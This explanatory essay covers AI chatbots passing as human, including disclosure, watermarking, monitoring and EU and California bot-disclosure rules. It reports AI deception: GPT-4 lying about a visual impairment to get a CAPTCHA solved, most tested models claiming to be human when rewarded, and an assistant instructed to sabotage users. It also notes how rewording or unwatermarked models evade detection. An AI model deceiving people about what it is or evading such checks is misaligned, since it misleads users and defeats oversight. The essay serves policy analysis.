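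But people in the laboratory also lack some of their best defences. Interrogators had five minutes, or fifteen at most, and could send only short typed messages to a stranger. They couldn't ask for a phone call, talk to a mutual friend or suggest meeting in person. They also had little reason to try hard, because a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Jones and Bergen acknowledged in 2023 that using unpaid volunteers may have made people look worse at the task than they are. Someone about to transfer their savings has a much stronger reason to check, although victims of long cons often send the money anyway.

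More time might also help, but there is little evidence for it. In the five-minute version of the three-party test, interrogators did better against LLaMa in longer games. In the fifteen-minute version, Jones and Bergen found no link between accuracy and the number of messages. Neither result is much of a guide to a relationship that lasts for weeks, in which a bot has more time to build trust but also more chances to contradict itself.

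The claim also depends on a competent operator. The machines that passed used prompts the researchers had chosen after trying many others, and GPT-4.5 did far worse without its persona. A careless scammer's bot could well do worse in ordinary life than these models did in the laboratory. The lower bound is most convincing for a well-prepared bot in a brief, casual exchange, such as a forum thread, where people have little reason to check who is writing.

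## Disclosure, watermarks and regulation

If people cannot reliably spot a bot, they have to be told when they are dealing with one. Bergen does not appear to have said publicly whether the law should require such disclosure. According to UC San Diego's 2026 release, the researchers hope their work will help the public understand "what kinds of safeguards society may need", but no specific safeguards are given there. Jones and Bergen set out their policy views most fully in their 2024 review, which surveys seven kinds of countermeasure but does not draft a law. Their firmest conclusion is that limiting the harm from persuasive AI will probably require restrictions on how models are released, accessed and used. They also think it is fair to put the burden on developers and distributors, but add that there is little evidence on how well any of the measures work.

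### Marking, monitoring and liability

One measure in the review is to require companies to watermark AI-generated content. A platform or a reader could then check where a message came from, which Jones and Bergen think could help against impersonation, fraud and astroturfing.

In plain text, the watermark has to lie in the choice of words. One common design uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step, then favours one half. People who don't know the key will choose a favoured word about 50% of the time. Suppose the watermarked model does so 70% of the time. A 200-word message from it will contain about 140 favoured words, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-word message will contain about 14, but one in 17 human messages of that length will contain at least 14 too. Short chat messages are therefore much harder to check individually than essays.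 Rewording also weakens the signal, and there is no signal if the operator runs a model without the watermarking software.

Jones and Bergen discuss a proposal by Evans and colleagues that would let otherwise truthful AI systems write falsehoods, such as fiction, if a caveat came first. They point out that a bad actor could generate the falsehood and delete the caveat before passing it on. A visible "written by AI" label is just as easy to delete. Jones and Bergen don't name a weakness particular to watermarks.

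Developers can also monitor what their models write when people use the models through the developers' own servers. But anyone with enough computing power can download an open model, such as LLaMa-3.1-405B from the three-party Turing test, and run it unobserved. Jones and Bergen consider whether sites that host open models, such as Hugging Face, should require safety certificates, but suspect this would inconvenience honest users without stopping malicious ones. Social media companies could screen public posts regardless of which model wrote them. The review's claim that monitoring private messages is impossible seems too strong for services whose operators can read them, but its ethical objection to such monitoring still applies.

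Under outside certification, an independent body would test models before release. The review suggests METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or NIST, the US standards agency, and leaves open whether certification should be compulsory. Like monitoring, certification suits large laboratories that have commercial reasons to cooperate. The testers would also need to try good persona prompts. Otherwise, they could certify a model as harmless even though it passes as human when given such a prompt.

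The review also mentions changing the law so that developers are liable for harm to users. Regulators would then not have to specify every safeguard in advance. But a victim would have to show which company's model was involved, which victims seldom know.

Jones and Bergen expect any AI law to be hard to write. A broad definition of harm could stifle innovation, while a narrow one would let companies follow the law's wording while defeating its purpose, as carmakers did when they designed software specifically to pass emissions tests. Enforcement is also difficult because the necessary hardware and algorithms are widely available and have many legitimate uses. A national law would also have little effect on operators abroad. Some researchers propose tracking specialised chips internationally, but this would work less well if better algorithms let people train capable models on ordinary hardware.

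### Dennett's harder line

Dennett wanted compulsory watermarks on AI output to support his proposed ban on counterfeit people. According to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, his model was the EURion constellation, a pattern on banknotes that copying equipment can recognise. Phones, computers and televisions would carry software that detected a similar mark in AI output and interrupted it with a warning. Dennett called for "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled the watermarks or passed on technology without them. He also wanted to hold companies liable for misuse of their products and of anything those products produced.

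An advantage of his scheme is that readers would not need to check anything themselves. But the comparison with banknotes is weaker here. A forger needs a scanner or a printer, which the manufacturer can design to block the copying of money. A scammer who already has an open model on a hard drive can generate text without the mark, so the victim's phone will not give a warning.

In an interview quoted by jmason (2026), a personal blog, Dennett said that a ban "won't be perfect" but would help, and that making an AI more human should be "a mark of shame, not pride". The second remark goes further than any disclosure rule. A charming AI companion that discloses what it is would satisfy such a rule, but its makers would still have done something Dennett thought shameful. The companion could still help debase human company, which worries Jones and Bergen.

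### What disclosure changes

Disclosure corrects a false belief about who is speaking, but several studies in Jones and Bergen's review suggest that it need not end the speaker's influence. Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, knowing that it was an AI. Their belief fell by about 16.5 percentage points more than that of people who had an unrelated conversation, and the effect lasted at least two months. Professional fact-checkers examined 128 of the model's claims and found 99.2% of them true. If people were persuaded mainly by the facts, it makes sense that disclosure did not prevent this, because a fact is as useful from a machine as from a person. But the study had no group that thought it was talking to a human, so it can't show whether disclosure reduced the effect.

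Disclosure doesn't prevent less rational kinds of influence either. Participants in a study by Phuong and colleagues knew they were talking to Google's Gemini models, and about 40% still clicked a risky link. After talking to the most persuasive model, people gave £4 of a £20 bonus to charity, while those who had no conversation gave £2.50. In another task, over 60% said they felt a personal connection with the chatbot.

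Disclosure seems to matter much more in selling. YouGov describes an experiment in which chatbots outperformed inexperienced salespeople when customers weren't told they were AI, but sales fell by 80% when this was disclosed. This may be because people who join a study have agreed to talk to an AI, whereas customers can end the conversation. Karinshak and colleagues found that people trusted health messages less when they were labelled as coming from AI than when they were credited to doctors, but this result is harder to interpret because it mixes distrust of machines with respect for doctors.

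A fall of that size also gives companies a strong reason not to disclose voluntarily, since they could lose sales to competitors who don't. A legal duty to disclose removes this disadvantage if it applies to all of them. Disclosure should be most effective against appeals that depend on coming from a real person.

People can know that a system is an AI without knowing whose interests it serves. In an experiment by Benton and colleagues, participants had 30 minutes to make a simulated business decision based on 40,000 words of material. They had an AI assistant and were offered $30 for the right answer. When the researchers instructed the assistant to sabotage participants aggressively, 56% made the wrong decision, compared with 19% of those with a helpful assistant. A notice that the assistant was an AI would not have revealed its instructions.

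Peter, West and Riemer (2025) want the law to require disclosure but think disclosure "will not be enough", because people readily trust and confide in chatbots. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, an essay republished by the University of Sydney, they propose a test that rates how humanlike a system is. Companies would have to publish the rating, and legislators could set limits for particular uses and age groups. In *AI Passed the Turing Test*, Sexton responds to the Turing test results by similarly suggesting that chatbots be given safety ratings like those for films and video games.

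Jones and Bergen's win rates are close to the measure that Peter and colleagues want, although neither Jones nor Bergen appears to have proposed using them for regulation. A rating based on them would have to specify the prompt, since GPT-4.5 did far worse when it wasn't prompted to adopt a persona.

Disclosure would be useful even if some operators ignored it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 strangers online are bots, and 80 of those bots identify themselves. Only 20 of the 920 unlabelled strangers would then be bots, so the chance that an unlabelled stranger is a bot would fall from 10% to about 2%. But those 20 bots would belong to the operators most willing to break the law, and people used to labels might trust unlabelled bots more.

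### The European Union's rules

Wadler (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, called Dennett's proposal sensible and asked whether anybody was campaigning for such a law. The European Union now has a milder law in Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left Article 50 almost unchanged. The one exception gave generative systems already on the market a grace period to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December 2026.

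Under Article 50, companies that provide chatbots and other interactive systems must design them to tell people, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks in the systems' output, including text. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

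Guidelines on the article from the European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body, apply the duty to disclose to bots on social networks and to AI agents that deal with people on somebody's behalf. These agents must also reveal whom they act for, which is part of what the participants in Benton and colleagues' experiment could not see. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a watermark that people can't perceive. A system must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

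Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI, but the European Commission limits this to cases where there is almost no doubt. It reasons that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are talking to a human, and that people who know chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one. Jones and Bergen's experiments support both points.

The duty covers only direct contact between a person and a system. If someone properly reviews an AI's reply and sends it as their own, they need not mention the AI. This spares people who use AI to help with their letters, but it also lets dating app users send AI-written flirtation without disclosing it. The Act also exempts AI undercover agents if the law authorises them for criminal investigations. Dennett's ban on making counterfeit people would seem to rule out such agents.

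Systems used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell AI from humans in spoken conversation, which is very close to what Jones and Bergen do with text. Open-source systems are not exempt, but someone who publishes only a model, not a complete system, has no duty under Article 50. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a bot, and that person may be anonymous.

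National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rules apply to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. Large foreign companies therefore have good reason to comply, but a scam compound in Myanmar has much less to fear from an EU regulator. Jones and Bergen describe this cross-border problem.

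### California and the developers' own rules

California has had a bot disclosure law since 2019, before the recent advances in generative AI, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Bergen mentioned both aims in UC San Diego's release, along with a third, getting people to share their social security numbers. The bot law does not cover that, although other laws deal with identity theft.

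Before California passed the law, EFF, a digital rights group, objected that platforms can't always tell whether an account belongs to a bot, a human or a human working with a machine. Platforms can guess from network addresses, mouse movements and typing rhythm, but determined operators can defeat these checks, which can also misclassify people who use privacy tools or dictate their messages. *Regulating Bot Speech*, a law review article, adds that enforcement could unmask anonymous speakers. The Turing tests strengthen this objection, because a real person mistaken for a machine might have to give up their anonymity to prove they are human.

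Jones and Bergen cite another California bill, AB 3211, as an example of a watermarking requirement. It had stalled in the state Senate by the time they released the review, and it never became law. In 2024 California did pass the AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio. Its marking rules don't cover text, so they would not expose a counterfeit person who communicates only in text.

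AI developers also have their own disclosure rules. Anthropic's constitution, for example, allows its Claude models to play a persona but not to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight leading models against the general principle that people should know when they are talking to an AI. All eight concealed that they were AIs when the operator told them to. Seven claimed to be human even without such an instruction, when the task rewarded it.

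In an early example of AI deception that Jones and Bergen mention in their review, GPT-4 asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out of websites. When the worker asked why it needed help, it claimed to be a person with a visual impairment. A company that builds a bot on a leading model therefore can't assume that the bot will disclose what it is on request, as EU law now requires. The company has to test the bot on tasks where lying would help it succeed.
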